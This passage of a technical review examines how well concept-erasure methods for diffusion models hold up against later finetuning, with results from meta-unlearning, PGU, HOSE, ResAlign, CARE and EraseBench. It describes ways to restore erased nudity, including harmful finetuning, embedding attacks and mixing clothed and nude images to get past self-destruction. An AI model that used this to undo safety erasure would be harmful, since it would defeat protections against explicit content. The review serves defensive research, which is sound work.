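The early failure fits the idea of self-destruction, but the recovery shows that harmful finetuning can repair the damage it causes. By step 50, nudity appeared in 18.3% of the test images, compared with 28.2% for plain UCE. The finetuning images showed women and used the prompt "bare woman", so the attacker was retraining the related concept along with the target.

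The pictures also lack a comparison with plain UCE, which matters because harmful finetuning may damage related concepts in any erased model. This happens in the earlier two-weight example, which has no meta objective. The edit changed the weights to (1, −4/3), giving an output of 1 for the neighbour and 0 for the target. One finetuning step on the target raises its output to 0.7 and the neighbour's to 1.56, though the neighbour's should stay at 1. With further steps, the target regains its original output of 1.4 and the neighbour's reaches 2.12.

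The example also shows that a neighbour's failure doesn't necessarily stop relearning, because the target recovers completely while the neighbour gets worse. Self-destruction could hinder an attacker only if it destroyed something the target needs. Someone who wants nude pictures may not care that the model can no longer draw a dog, and only losing its ability to draw bodies or skin would stop them.

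A better test would measure how often a classifier recognises women, clothed people and faces throughout the 300 harmful steps, in both the plain and the meta-unlearned model. It would also show what the low nudity scores mean, because an image without nudity counts as a success whether it shows a clothed woman or nothing recognisable.

### Image quality before finetuning

A model that fails under attack is useful only if it works normally before the attack. Gao and colleagues tested normal performance with 10,000 captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. They measured the CLIP score and FID. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means they are more alike.

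| Method | FID, plain / meta | CLIP score, plain / meta |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 16.01 / 16.98 | 30.32 / 30.20 |
| ESD-u-3 | 20.52 / 19.98 | 29.65 / 29.86 |
| ESD-f-3 | 21.38 / 18.54 | 30.00 / 29.93 |
| SDD | 21.12 / 21.78 | 29.27 / 30.61 |
| UCE | 17.59 / 19.20 | 31.01 / 31.25 |
| RECE | 17.47 / 18.19 | 30.70 / 30.23 |

The original model had an FID of 16.71 and a CLIP score of 31.09. Adding the meta objective made FID slightly worse for four variants and better for two, so it did no obvious general damage. But these scores are averages over varied everyday scenes, so damage to the few concepts closest to nudity might not show up in them. In the researchers' published pictures, a desk, a dog, a house and "a beautiful woman" look similar with and without the meta objective.

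Meta-unlearning did almost nothing to stop prompt attacks. One attack succeeded 64.8% of the time against RECE alone and 62.7% with meta-unlearning added, a difference of three images if the test again used 142. The attack could still produce nudity in most cases, so the erasure was far from complete.

### Characters and styles in SDXL

Gao and colleagues also tried meta-unlearning on SDXL. They used ESD-u-1 to erase two cartoon characters, SpongeBob and Snoopy, and the styles of two painters, Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan. They then finetuned the models for 100 steps on new pictures of the target, such as SpongeBob riding a bike.

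In the published examples, the plain erased models draw the characters and styles again after finetuning, and the meta-unlearned ones don't. The nudity examples, with ESD-u-1 and UCE, show the same contrast. These results suggest that the method isn't limited to nudity or to one model, but they have no scores. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 28.2% of images from the meta-unlearned UCE model still contained nudity after 100 finetuning steps on the varied harmful set. At that rate, a few images could easily all be harmless.

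### Could it harm honest users?

An honest user who finetunes a meta-unlearned model on certain pictures might trigger the failure intended for attackers. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* criticises the method for this, arguing that self-destruction cannot distinguish malicious from legitimate finetuning.

Gao and colleagues report that no self-destruction occurred after 100 steps on the clean set. Their example pictures of dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees look normal, which counts against the broadest form of this criticism. But these are easy cases, because none of them has much in common with nudity.

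Finetuning can damage the retained concepts whatever the user intends, because the update depends only on the gradient. For finetuning data $D$, a small step damages them if $\nabla\mathcal{L}_D\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_R$ is negative. Meta-unlearning tries to make this product negative for nudity, and the closer the gradient of a user's data is to nudity's, the more likely the product is to be negative for that data too. Pictures of swimwear, classical sculpture or skin conditions would therefore be a much harder test of whether harmless finetuning is safe than pictures of desks. Portraits of clothed people might be safer, since they resemble the retain set.

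The more a defence relies on overlap between concepts, the harder it is to make the model fail on one concept and still train normally on a related one. If nudity and swimwear share most of their features, for example, it may be impossible.

### Tests by other researchers

Two independent studies tested meta-unlearning against benign finetuning. Both found that it helped, but neither tested whether related concepts failed.

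*Projected Gradient Unlearning* added the meta objective to ESD-u and repeated its ten-stage finetuning test. Golf balls, which had returned at the first stage without protection, never reached the 30% detection threshold for a return. Their highest detection rate fell from 75.0% to 22.5%. Van Gogh's style still returned, at the seventh stage instead of the sixth, but its highest detection rate fell from 71.4% to 35.2%, just above the threshold.

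The paper suggests that meta-unlearning protects objects better than styles because a style is spread over more of the network and can return in more ways than the inner loop simulates. This is only a guess, since the comparison covers just one object and one style. The paper also reports that the method takes about two hours of training and needs more than 40 GB of graphics memory.

In the second test, Li, Gu and colleagues (*Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, 2025) finetuned models for 200 steps on images from two benign datasets, DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB, which include human characters and artistic styles. They then measured how often the models produced sexual content when given prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts likely to produce inappropriate images.

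| Model | Before finetuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| Meta-unlearning | Not reported | 11.3% | 15.2% |

The rates after meta-unlearning were about a third lower than after ESD. Without a score from before finetuning, we can't tell how much of this difference already existed. Li and colleagues say that meta-unlearning did better than all the methods in their main comparison, but AdvUnlearn had a slightly lower rate on DreamBench++. Their own method, ResAlign, doesn't try to damage related concepts, and it did better than ESD, meta-unlearning and AdvUnlearn on both datasets.

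One of the two reasons the ResAlign paper gives for meta-unlearning doing worse than ResAlign is that it simulates finetuning with a fixed dataset and fixed settings, so the protection may not carry over to others. The paper's ablation makes this plausible. When ResAlign simulated finetuning with one dataset, the rate after finetuning on DreamBench++ was 18.3%, and varying the simulated data reduced it to 3.2%.

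The other reason is that meta-unlearning supposedly ignores how changing the starting weights alters the simulated finetuning step. But Gao and colleagues describe an outer update that differentiates through that step, and *Projected Gradient Unlearning* also describes the method as using second-order gradients. The confusion may come from the first-order formula above, which shows what the objective rewards but not necessarily how the algorithm computes its updates.

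### Harder attacks

The attack was short, at 300 steps, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues' benign finetuning usually ran for 1,000. On the single-prompt set, most of the meta-unlearned models' scores were still rising between 200 and 300 steps, and UCE's rose from 21.1% to 43.0%. On the varied set, several levelled off below the plain models' scores. Longer runs would show whether meta-unlearning lowers the level that nudity eventually reaches or only delays the rise.

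The type of finetuning may matter as much as its length. LoRA moves the weights along different paths from the plain gradient steps in the inner loop, and a higher learning rate could carry the model past the region where the gradients oppose each other. The first-order formula can't predict the result of either because it describes only small steps.

An attacker who knew about the defence could also mix pictures of clothed women with the nude ones. The clothed pictures would repair the related concept while the nude ones retrained the target. If the two gradients still opposed each other, each kind of picture would undo some of the other's progress, and the attack would take longer. The delay might be small if the opposition lasted only a few steps, as the pictures of "woman" suggest.

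Li and colleagues argue that complete resistance to harmful data may be impossible, because an attacker can teach the model the erased concept from examples, as if it were new. Diffusion models learn new concepts from very few pictures, and a defence that stopped this altogether would probably also prevent much of the finetuning that honest users want.

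## Can the overlap be reduced, and does that slow relearning?

Researchers have reduced overlap in small language models and slowed relearning in image models, but they haven't shown that reducing overlap slows relearning. The study that measured a reduction did no finetuning afterwards, and the studies that slowed relearning didn't measure overlap.

Some methods confine the erasing edit to directions that neighbouring concepts don't use, which leaves the overlap unchanged. Others train a model so that its representations overlap less. A third group aims to make the erased model resist relearning during later finetuning, regardless of how much its concepts overlap.

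### Keeping the edit away from neighbours

Projected gradient unlearning (PGU) began as an unlearning method for image classifiers. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, from April 2026, turns it into an extra step that hardens a model after another method has erased the concept. It works as follows:

1. **Record what the neighbours use.** Choose retained concepts that look like the target, such as pearls and eggs for a golf ball. Run the erased U-Net on prompts that name them, and record the input $r$ to each linear and convolutional layer.
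2. **Build the retained subspace.** For each layer, add up $C=\sum_i r_i r_i^\top$ and find its eigenvectors. Keep the leading ones until their eigenvalues make up a share $\gamma$ of the total. The matrix $P$ projects onto these directions.
3. **Train with projected gradients.** Train for another 100 steps, but replace each layer's gradient $G$ with $G(I-P)$. For ESD models, the loss is the ESD loss again.

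If an input $r$ lies in the retained subspace, then $Pr=r$ and $G(I-P)r=0$, so the update doesn't change the layer's output for that input. According to the paper, this preserves retained concepts exactly. But with $\gamma=0.7$, up to 30% of the total squared size of the recorded activations can lie outside the subspace, and the update can change the layer's output for that part.

#### Why might this block relearning?

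The paper argues that neighbours that look like the target use the same features, so the projection blocks the gradients most likely to bring the target back. It claims that later finetuning "cannot undo the achieved erasure". But the algorithm applies the projection only during the hardening steps. Later finetuning uses ordinary gradients, which can point in any direction.

A more plausible reason is that finetuning changes a layer only along the inputs that the finetuning data produce, as Chen, Hsieh and colleagues pointed out for language models. If the finetuning pictures produce activations inside the retained subspace, their updates are at right angles to the hardening edit and leave it in place. This wouldn't protect the original erasure, because it didn't use the projection.

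It also wouldn't explain any benefit for UCE or Receler. For those methods, the hardening loss is the ordinary diffusion loss on the retained prompts. The target doesn't appear in it, and the projection then removes most of the loss's gradient.

#### Results on golf balls and Van Gogh

The researchers applied PGU to four kinds of erased model and repeated George and colleagues' ten-stage finetuning test, with 50 new images at each stage. They used the same criteria to decide whether an erased concept had returned, including a detection rate of at least 30%.

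| Erasure | Target | Detected before finetuning | Return without PGU | Return with PGU | Highest detection rate, without / with PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | Golf ball | About 5% | Stage 1 | Stage 4 | 75.0% / 40.0% |
| ESD-u | Van Gogh | About 5% | Stage 6 | None | 71.4% / 28.6% |
| ESD-x | Golf ball | About 5% | Stage 4 | Stage 4 | 55.0% / not given |
| ESD-x | Van Gogh | About 5% | None | None | 19% / 14% |
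| UCE | Golf ball | 80% | Erasure had failed | Erasure had failed | 95% / 95% |
| UCE | Van Gogh | 11% | None | None | 24% / 14% |
| Receler | Golf ball | About 5% | None | None | 20% / 25% |
| Receler | Van Gogh | 0% | None | None | 0% / 0% |

PGU clearly helped the two ESD-u models. Golf balls came back after 50 images without PGU and after 200 with it. Van Gogh's style fell from 71.4% to 28.6%, just under the 30% threshold and so close to it that "no return" overstates the result. Even with 100 test images, the standard error would be about 4.5 percentage points, which is more than the gap to the threshold but much less than the drop.

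PGU helped less with ESD-x. Van Gogh's style didn't return even without PGU. Golf balls returned at the fourth stage with all four values of $\gamma$ the researchers tried, and whether the retained concepts were other sports balls or things that look like golf balls. The researchers' explanation is that ESD-x breaks the link between the words and the picture but leaves the model able to draw a golf ball, so finetuning only has to repair the link.

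The best value of $\gamma$ depended on the target. For golf balls erased with ESD-u, protection improved as $\gamma$ rose, with the concept returning at the second stage for 0.3 and at the fourth for 0.9. Van Gogh did not return with 0.5 or 0.7, but returned at the eighth stage with 0.3 and 0.9. The table uses the best setting for each model, chosen on the same test, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high.

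The researchers also didn't compare PGU with 100 more steps of ordinary ESD, which might have helped too. The golf-ball results do suggest that the projection matters, because the setting that discarded the most gradient protected the model best. PGU slowed relearning in two cases, but the researchers didn't measure how much the target and retained concepts overlapped before or after hardening, so it is unknown whether PGU reduced the overlap.

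### Orthogonal subspaces in closed-form editing

*HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), short for hierarchical orthogonal subspace erasure, applies a similar restriction to closed-form editing. UCE adds an erasure term to a preservation term, so its solution compromises between the two. HOSE instead allows changes only in directions that ordinary captions hardly use.

To find these directions, it collects text embeddings for the concepts to keep and calculates the eigenvectors of $C_P C_P^\top$, where the columns of $C_P$ are those embeddings. The eigenvectors with eigenvalues below a threshold span the editing space, and $P_0$ projects onto it. If $d$ is the difference between the target's embedding and the anchor's, the edited key or value matrix is

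$$W' = W-\frac{W d\,(P_0 d)^\top}{\|P_0 d\|^2}$$

This gives $W'd=0$, so the target produces the same key or value as the anchor. An embedding at right angles to the editing space produces the same output as before.

The formula also shows that more overlap requires a larger edit. The size of the edit is $\|Wd\|/\|P_0d\|$, so it grows as less of $d$ lies in the editing space. If only a tenth of its length lies there, the edit must be ten times as large as without the projection. If none of it does, no edit of this kind can erase the target.

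#### How orthogonal is the edit?

HOSE sets its thresholds as fractions of the largest eigenvalue. To erase nudity and violence, Wei and colleagues used 0.05 in the shallow layers of the U-Net, 0.06 in the middle layers and 0.2 in most of the deeper ones. These fractions aren't close to zero, and one large shared component can make the thresholds much looser by raising the largest eigenvalue.

Suppose the retained embeddings are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), the vectors used earlier to illustrate cosine similarity. The nonzero eigenvalues are 201 and 1, so the smaller is about 0.005 times the larger. HOSE would therefore protect what the two concepts have in common but allow edits along the direction that distinguishes them.

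The thresholds control how much HOSE erases and how much it preserves. Wei and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured erasure by counting the exposed body parts that the detector NudeNet found in images generated from I2P prompts, and measured preservation with FID on everyday scenes.

| Model | Body parts detected | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 560 | 32.57 |
| UCE | 159 | 38.60 |
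| RECE | 98 | 40.37 |
| HOSE, shallow threshold in every layer | 178 | 31.26 |
| HOSE, deep threshold in every layer | 54 | 40.28 |
| HOSE, different thresholds by depth | 116 | 34.87 |

The version with different thresholds preserved image quality better than UCE or RECE, at a similar overall level of erasure. But it was less effective at erasing exposed female breasts, which the detector found 56 times after HOSE, compared with 38 after UCE and 20 after RECE.

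#### Concepts that were hard to separate

Wei and colleagues also erased five objects one at a time. Detection of the target fell by 97 percentage points for parachutes, 90 for churches and 83 for English springers, but by only 64 for tench and 56 for cassette players. They attribute the smaller drop for cassette players to overlap with other electronic devices. Enlarged pictures show blurring and distorted textures around the erased object.

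Erasing the tench also lowered detection of churches and cassette players by 11 points each. The researchers suggest that the edit suppressed shared features such as repetitive textures or watery backgrounds. This is a guess, since they didn't measure overlap between these objects. Most of the rates are multiples of 1/36, so each drop may represent only four images.

Wei and colleagues tested HOSE against two prompt attacks, which leave the weights unchanged, but not against finetuning, so it isn't known whether their orthogonal edit is any harder to reverse. They show that concepts overlap more in the early cross-attention layers than in the deeper ones and use this to justify different thresholds, but they don't report whether the edit changed that overlap.

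### Why protecting neighbours doesn't close the way back

A projection limits how much the erasing edit changes the neighbours, but later finetuning can still undo the edit. In the earlier model with two weights, the edit left the neighbour unchanged, as a projection would, and finetuning on the neighbour didn't reverse the edit. But finetuning on benign input A, which uses both weights, brought much of the target back.

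Adding A to the protected list wouldn't solve the problem, because the neighbour and A together use every direction in this small model, leaving no room to erase the target. A larger model has more room, but a protected list can't cover everything that someone might later use for finetuning.

Harmful finetuning can get around the protection however complete the list is. The edit has to lie at least partly in directions that the target's activations use, or it wouldn't change the target's output. Pictures of the target produce activations in those directions, so training on these pictures can reverse the edit.

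Protecting the neighbouring concepts might even make the target easier to relearn, if Gao and colleagues are right that intact neighbours help a model relearn it. The ESD-x golf ball results also suggest that when an edit only breaks the link between a word and a picture, protecting the neighbours does nothing to remove the picture.

### Training a less entangled model

A more direct approach is to change the overlap itself. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) did this with language models in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They varied how entangled biology was with other subjects while keeping the training data and unlearning algorithms the same.

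#### How the researchers controlled entanglement

Six models, each with 254 million parameters, were trained on English Wikipedia. The forget set was the biology articles, about 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment were the close neighbours, and the retain set was everything else.

To separate biology from the rest, they used selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, had introduced as a way to remove knowledge. It reserves a small part of every layer block for biology, in this case one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. Training then depends on the article:

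- A biology article updates only the reserved weights.
- For a random 10% of other articles, the model runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- The other 90% train the whole model in the ordinary way.

One model was trained without masking, and the others with masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. Wybitul and colleagues then compared the models' final-layer representations using three measures, including the Entanglement Score of Zhao and colleagues. On all three, biology moved further from the other subjects as masking increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

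The retain set and the close neighbours also moved apart, by three to four times less, even though masking treated them the same way. The researchers suspect this happened because articles on medicine and chemistry contain some biology.

#### The effect on unlearning

Each model then went through three unlearning methods. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, especially on words the model predicts confidently, while training on the retain set. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set and pushes the weights away from their starting values. RMU, described earlier, disrupts the model's activations.

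The researchers compared the models by how much the retain loss had risen once each method had raised the biology loss by 0.4. With weighted gradient ascent and RMU, this rise was about four times smaller in the least entangled models than in the one without masking. With weight divergence regularisation, it was only about 1.3 times smaller, and the margins of error overlapped.

The close neighbours benefited less consistently. Weighted gradient ascent again did about a quarter as much damage to them in the less entangled models. Weight divergence regularisation gave a similar order, again with overlapping errors, but RMU showed no clear pattern.

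This is better evidence than a comparison of different forget sets, because the facts to forget are the same for every model. But masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a small set of weights, so the benefit might come from where that knowledge is stored rather than how much its representations overlap. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties too. They also trained only one model at each level of masking, although they repeated the unlearning five times.

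The study didn't include finetuning after unlearning, so it shows that lower entanglement can make unlearning less damaging, but not that lower entanglement slows relearning. To test that, researchers could use the same six models, unlearn biology to the same loss in each one, and then count how many steps of identical finetuning are needed to restore the lost knowledge.

#### A related relearning test

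Shilov and colleagues did test relearning, but they removed the knowledge differently. They trained a model with masking throughout, set its biology weights to zero, and finetuned it on equal amounts of biology and other text. They counted the steps until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model, and ran the same test on three other models.

| Model | Steps to recover | Biology text used, in tokens |
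|---|---|---|
| Trained normally, then unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Trained without biology or its close neighbours | 350 | 92 million |
| Trained with masking, biology weights set to zero | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model took seven times as long to relearn as the RMU model. This might be because biology shared less with the rest of the network, but RMU may also have removed less biology knowledge. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to apply RMU to the masked model as well.

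The two models trained on filtered text offer a more useful comparison. One was trained on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment but not biology, and the other on none of these subjects. The first needed only 25 fewer steps out of 350, which suggests that knowing related subjects does not greatly speed up learning biology. The RMU model, by contrast, had once learned biology and needed only 50 steps in total.

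In this test, something left over from the original training seems to have mattered far more than knowledge of the neighbours. However, the neighbouring articles contained a little biology, which may explain part of the small advantage they gave, and the finetuning text could have taught the last model about the neighbours. The models were also small, and loss on Wikipedia text may behave quite differently from a model's ability to draw nudity.

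#### An attempt with images

LCFDSD is meant to make harmful images harder to relearn by separating them from harmless ones in a diffusion model's latent space. It trains the model to move the two distributions apart and penalizes other changes. Li and colleagues applied two versions of it to a model that had already undergone erasure with ESD, then finetuned the resulting models on the benign datasets DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB.

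Both versions ended up generating more sexual content than ESD alone. On DreamBench++, the rates were 22.4% and 24.7%, compared with 16.6% for ESD. One version's rate rose less during finetuning, by 6.3 percentage points compared with 9.8 for ESD, but it started much higher, at 18.3%.

Image quality also suffered, with FID scores of 47.2 and 31.7, compared with 16.9 for both ESD and the original model. LCFDSD was designed to resist harmful finetuning, not for this test. Li and colleagues also didn't check whether the two distributions had moved apart, so the result can't show whether separating them would help.

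### Preparing the model for finetuning

*Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) had already reported that suppressed content can return after finetuning on harmless images. ResAlign, the method of Li and colleagues, takes this return into account during erasure. Let $\mathcal{L}_T$ be the diffusion loss on explicit images, $\theta'$ the weights after simulated finetuning, and $\mathcal{R}$ a penalty for changing the model's response to harmless prompts. ResAlign minimises

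$$-\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{R}(\theta)+\beta\,[\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_T(\theta')]$$

The first term erases the target, and the bracket measures how much finetuning would undo.

#### Simulating the finetuning

To reduce the bracket, the algorithm has to know how a change in the starting weights affects the finetuned ones. Following this through every finetuning step would take too much memory. Li and colleagues instead treat the finetuned weights as the ones that minimise

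$$\mathcal{L}_D(\theta')+\frac{1}{2s}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the loss on the finetuning data and $s$ controls how far the weights can move. For a single weight, if $\mathcal{L}_D$ has curvature $h$, a small change in the starting value changes the end point by $1/(1+sh)$ times as much. When the curvature is large, finetuning ends in nearly the same place wherever it starts.

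The simulated runs vary in data, learning rate, optimizer and length (5 to 30 steps), and include both full finetuning and LoRA. In the ablation mentioned earlier, most of the benefit came from varying the data. Varying both the data and the settings brought the rate of sexual content after finetuning on DreamBench++ down to 1.9%, compared with 22.7% without simulation.

#### How well did it work?

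The table adds three methods to Li and colleagues' earlier comparison, which measured sexual content in images from 931 I2P prompts. SafeGen trains the model to blur explicit images. IMMA, originally a way to stop people from teaching a model someone's face or style, also simulates finetuning.

| Model | Before finetuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
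| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| IMMA | Not reported | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| ResAlign with the ESD loss | 6.1% | 8.2% | 11.8% |

ResAlign had the lowest rates by a wide margin, and they stayed low when finetuning continued for 500 steps. Its FID was 18.2, only slightly worse than the original model's. After personalisation with common methods, such as DreamBooth on pictures of a dog or SVDiff on faces, the rate was at most 0.5%. ResAlign also worked on SDXL, where the rate rose from 3.3% to 4.4% after LoRA finetuning on the first of the two datasets and to 5.9% on the second.

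Some of the advantage may come from a stronger initial erasure. The standard version directly raises the loss on explicit images, which can turn the output for explicit prompts into a distorted mosaic. Such a model may be much further from drawing nudity than one would guess from its 0.1% score.

The version with the ESD loss is a fairer test, because it starts from almost the same rate as plain ESD. Its rate rose by 2.1 and 5.7 percentage points on the two datasets, compared with 9.8 and 15.3 for plain ESD, which suggests that it slows relearning. But the researchers finetuned this version with LoRA and finetuned all the weights of the plain ESD model, so part of the difference could come from the finetuning method.

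#### Does ResAlign reduce overlap?

Li and colleagues didn't measure overlap, but ResAlign may reduce one form of it. For a small finetuning step of size $\tau$, the first-order approximation used earlier gives

$$\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_T(\theta')\approx\tau\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_D(\theta)$$

The right-hand side is $\tau$ times the gradient alignment between the target and the finetuning data. Minimising it makes finetuning on that data less likely to improve the target, even if the two concepts still share most of their features.

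Li and colleagues explain the result differently. They suggest that ResAlign finds a flatter region, where small changes to the weights have little effect on harmful output. Their proof assumes that finetuning moves the weights in random directions that average to zero, which removes the gradient-alignment term from the calculation. Under that assumption, it makes no difference whether the finetuning pictures show swimwear or desks, so the proof can't show whether related concepts matter.

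Researchers could test the two explanations by measuring gradient alignment after ResAlign and after the same training with $\beta=0$. If alignment was lower with ResAlign and predicted which datasets brought back the most nudity, that would support the reduced-overlap explanation. If the harmful loss also changed less under random changes to the weights, flatness would probably be contributing too.

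ResAlign offers less protection when the finetuning data includes the erased content. Li and colleagues replaced some of the benign images with explicit ones, and every model, including ResAlign's, produced more sexual content as the share of explicit images grew. Once that share reached 20%, models using most of the other methods produced sexual content at close to the original model's rate, while ResAlign's rate stayed well below theirs.

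## What does strong erasure cost the related concepts?

If intact related concepts help a model relearn an erased one, one response is to erase some of them too. Many erasure methods already damage related concepts unintentionally, sometimes severely. For example, a model that no longer draws nudity may also stop drawing people. But the amount of damage depends heavily on the method, and an attempt to prove that some damage is unavoidable has serious gaps.

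### People, stars and fresh water

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, studied harmless concepts that often appear in the same pictures as the target, such as "person" with nudity, "stars" with Van Gogh's style and "freshwater" with the tench. They call these CARE concepts.

To measure how well a CARE concept $w^\star$ survives, they generated $S$ images from prompts such as "a person depicted in austere lateral portrait". CLIP then compared each image $x_s$ with the word $w^\star$ and a set $O$ of 80 unrelated object names. The CARE score is the share of images that matched $w^\star$ best:

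$$\text{CARE score}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{CLIP}(x_s,w^\star)=\max_{w\in\{w^\star\}\cup O}\text{CLIP}(x_s,w)\right]$$

The table gives the scores for some of the models. The last column shows how often nudity appeared under an attack that learns a new word embedding for it.

| Model | "Person" after erasing nudity | "Stars" after erasing Van Gogh | "Freshwater" after erasing the tench | Nudity under attack |
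|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 56.8% |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 53.4% |
| Adaptive Guided Erasure | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 27.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 65.5% |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 19.6% |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 11.1% |

STEREO searches for embeddings that bring the target back and then erases those too. It resisted the attack better than any other existing method in the comparison, but it also did the most damage to "person". Damage alone doesn't make a model robust, since AdvUnlearn also scored badly on "person" and the attack succeeded more often against it than against the original model.

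Human evaluators checked the images for the CARE concepts, and their counts had a correlation of 0.905 with the scores. The main exception was STEREO, which often produced figures so degraded that CLIP didn't recognise them as people.

The scores are less reliable than this correlation suggests. When Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar model, AdvUnlearn scored highest for "person" (0.80), above even the original model (0.47). They describe the ranking of the methods as consistent between CLIP and SigLIP, but the rank correlation between the published scores is only about 0.26. STEREO still scored well below the original model, at 0.28.

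#### Can a model lose nudity and keep people?

ReCARE, the researchers' own method, tries to protect the CARE concepts during erasure:

1. **Collect words.** Generate 500 images of the target, find the 50 words in CLIP's vocabulary that best match each one, and keep the 100 most frequent words.
2. **Filter them.** Group the words, then drop the group closest to the target, which contains words like "naked", and the group least related to it. A finer filter removes borderline words such as "stripped". Between 40 and 70 words usually remain, including "woman" and "figure" for nudity.
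3. **Train.** A retain loss preserves the model's response to these words. An erasure loss moves the response to "nudity", and to embeddings found with STEREO's search, towards the response to the retained words and away from the target.

ReCARE kept "person" almost intact and resisted the attack best, so erasing nudity doesn't have to damage a model's ability to generate people. But "person" is fairly easy to preserve, since most pictures of people show them clothed. Swimwear would be harder to preserve. ReCARE also erased nudity less completely than STEREO on one measure. Across 4,703 test prompts, a detector counted 37 exposed body parts after ReCARE and 20 after STEREO, compared with 209 for the original model.

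Some of STEREO's damage seems to come from its choice of anchors. A detector found people in 64% of the images when the anchor was "person" and in 92% when it was "figure."

### Tigers, guppies and keys

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended*, built a benchmark called EraseBench to test a wider range of neighbours. It covers four kinds of relation to the target:

- objects that look alike, such as tigers when the target is "cat"
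- artists with similar styles, such as Cézanne and Van Gogh
- members of the same broader category, such as guppies and goldfish
- pairs that go together, such as a lock and key or the sun and moon

The researchers applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used CLIP to check whether each image matched its prompt. The table gives the percentage that did.

| Model | Erased object | Similar objects | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
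|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

UCE preserved neighbouring concepts best but erased objects least thoroughly. Receler erased objects most thoroughly and did the most damage to similar artists. Receler's accuracy on members of the same category was 36.7%, compared with 92.1% for the original model.

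Locks and keys often appear together but don't look much alike, so damage can also reach concepts that appear with the target without resembling it. But this comparison doesn't include unrelated concepts, so some of the loss may be general damage to the model.

Pictures of related concepts can also get worse while remaining recognisable. Erasing cats lowered an automatic quality score, which is higher when an image has fewer visible flaws, from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE and to 74.6 with AdvUnlearn. UCE scored slightly lower even though it was best at keeping related concepts recognisable. Eleven people who compared 50 pairs of images also tended to prefer the original model's pictures to UCE's.

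#### Protecting the neighbours brings back the cat

Amara and colleagues then erased "cat" while adding related animals, such as tigers and panthers, to the retain set one at a time. This improved the pictures of related animals, though they still had flaws. Adding unrelated concepts, such as houses and boats, didn't help. But as the retain set grew, the cat gradually reappeared. The evidence for this is example pictures, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

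Broader erasure doesn't always do more damage. The quality score for similar objects was 71.9 when the researchers erased a concept alone, 78.3 when they also erased its synonyms, and 71.4 when they added unrelated concepts instead. Removing "kitten" along with "cat" may therefore be fairly harmless, while also removing "tiger" would take away something people want from the model.

EraseBench also includes sensitive pairs, such as nudity and the Venus de Milo, or fighting and boxing. The main results for these pairs combine erasure and preservation in a single score, so they don't show how much erasure degraded the harmless concepts.

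### Is some of the damage unavoidable?

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* presents a theorem that strong erasure must disturb any concept that overlaps with the target. Let $\theta^*$ be the original weights and $\theta$ the weights after erasure. For a prompt $p$, let $\Phi_\theta(p)$ be the activation at a chosen layer and $g(\theta,p)$ the probability that the image shows the target.

The theorem concerns two goals:

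- **Robust erasure:** For every possible prompt, including prompts that only hint at the target, $g(\theta,p)\le\varepsilon$. Perfect erasure means $\varepsilon=0$.
- **Concept preservation:** The average of $\|\Phi_\theta(p)-\Phi_{\theta^*}(p)\|$ over non-target prompts is below $\gamma$. These prompts come from choosing one of the other concepts at random and then a prompt for it.

It also makes two assumptions:

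- **Smoothness:** Between any two prompts, in either model, the probability of the target changes by at most $L$ times the distance between their activations.
- **Minimum displacement:** Robust erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some distance $\Delta>0$.

The theorem then states that

$$\gamma\;\ge\;\kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

where κ is the entanglement coefficient, the share of the target's activation region that other concepts also occupy. More overlap or stricter erasure raises the minimum disturbance. A larger $L$ lowers it, because a smaller movement can then be enough to remove the target. With κ = 0.81, ε = 0.05 and $L$ = 0.174, for example, the average activation would have to move by at least 4.4.

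The proof has four steps:

1. Take a prompt that always produced the target before erasure. The probability was 1 and is now at most ε, so it has fallen by at least 1 − ε.
2. By smoothness, the prompt's activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. The proof uses this value for $\Delta$.
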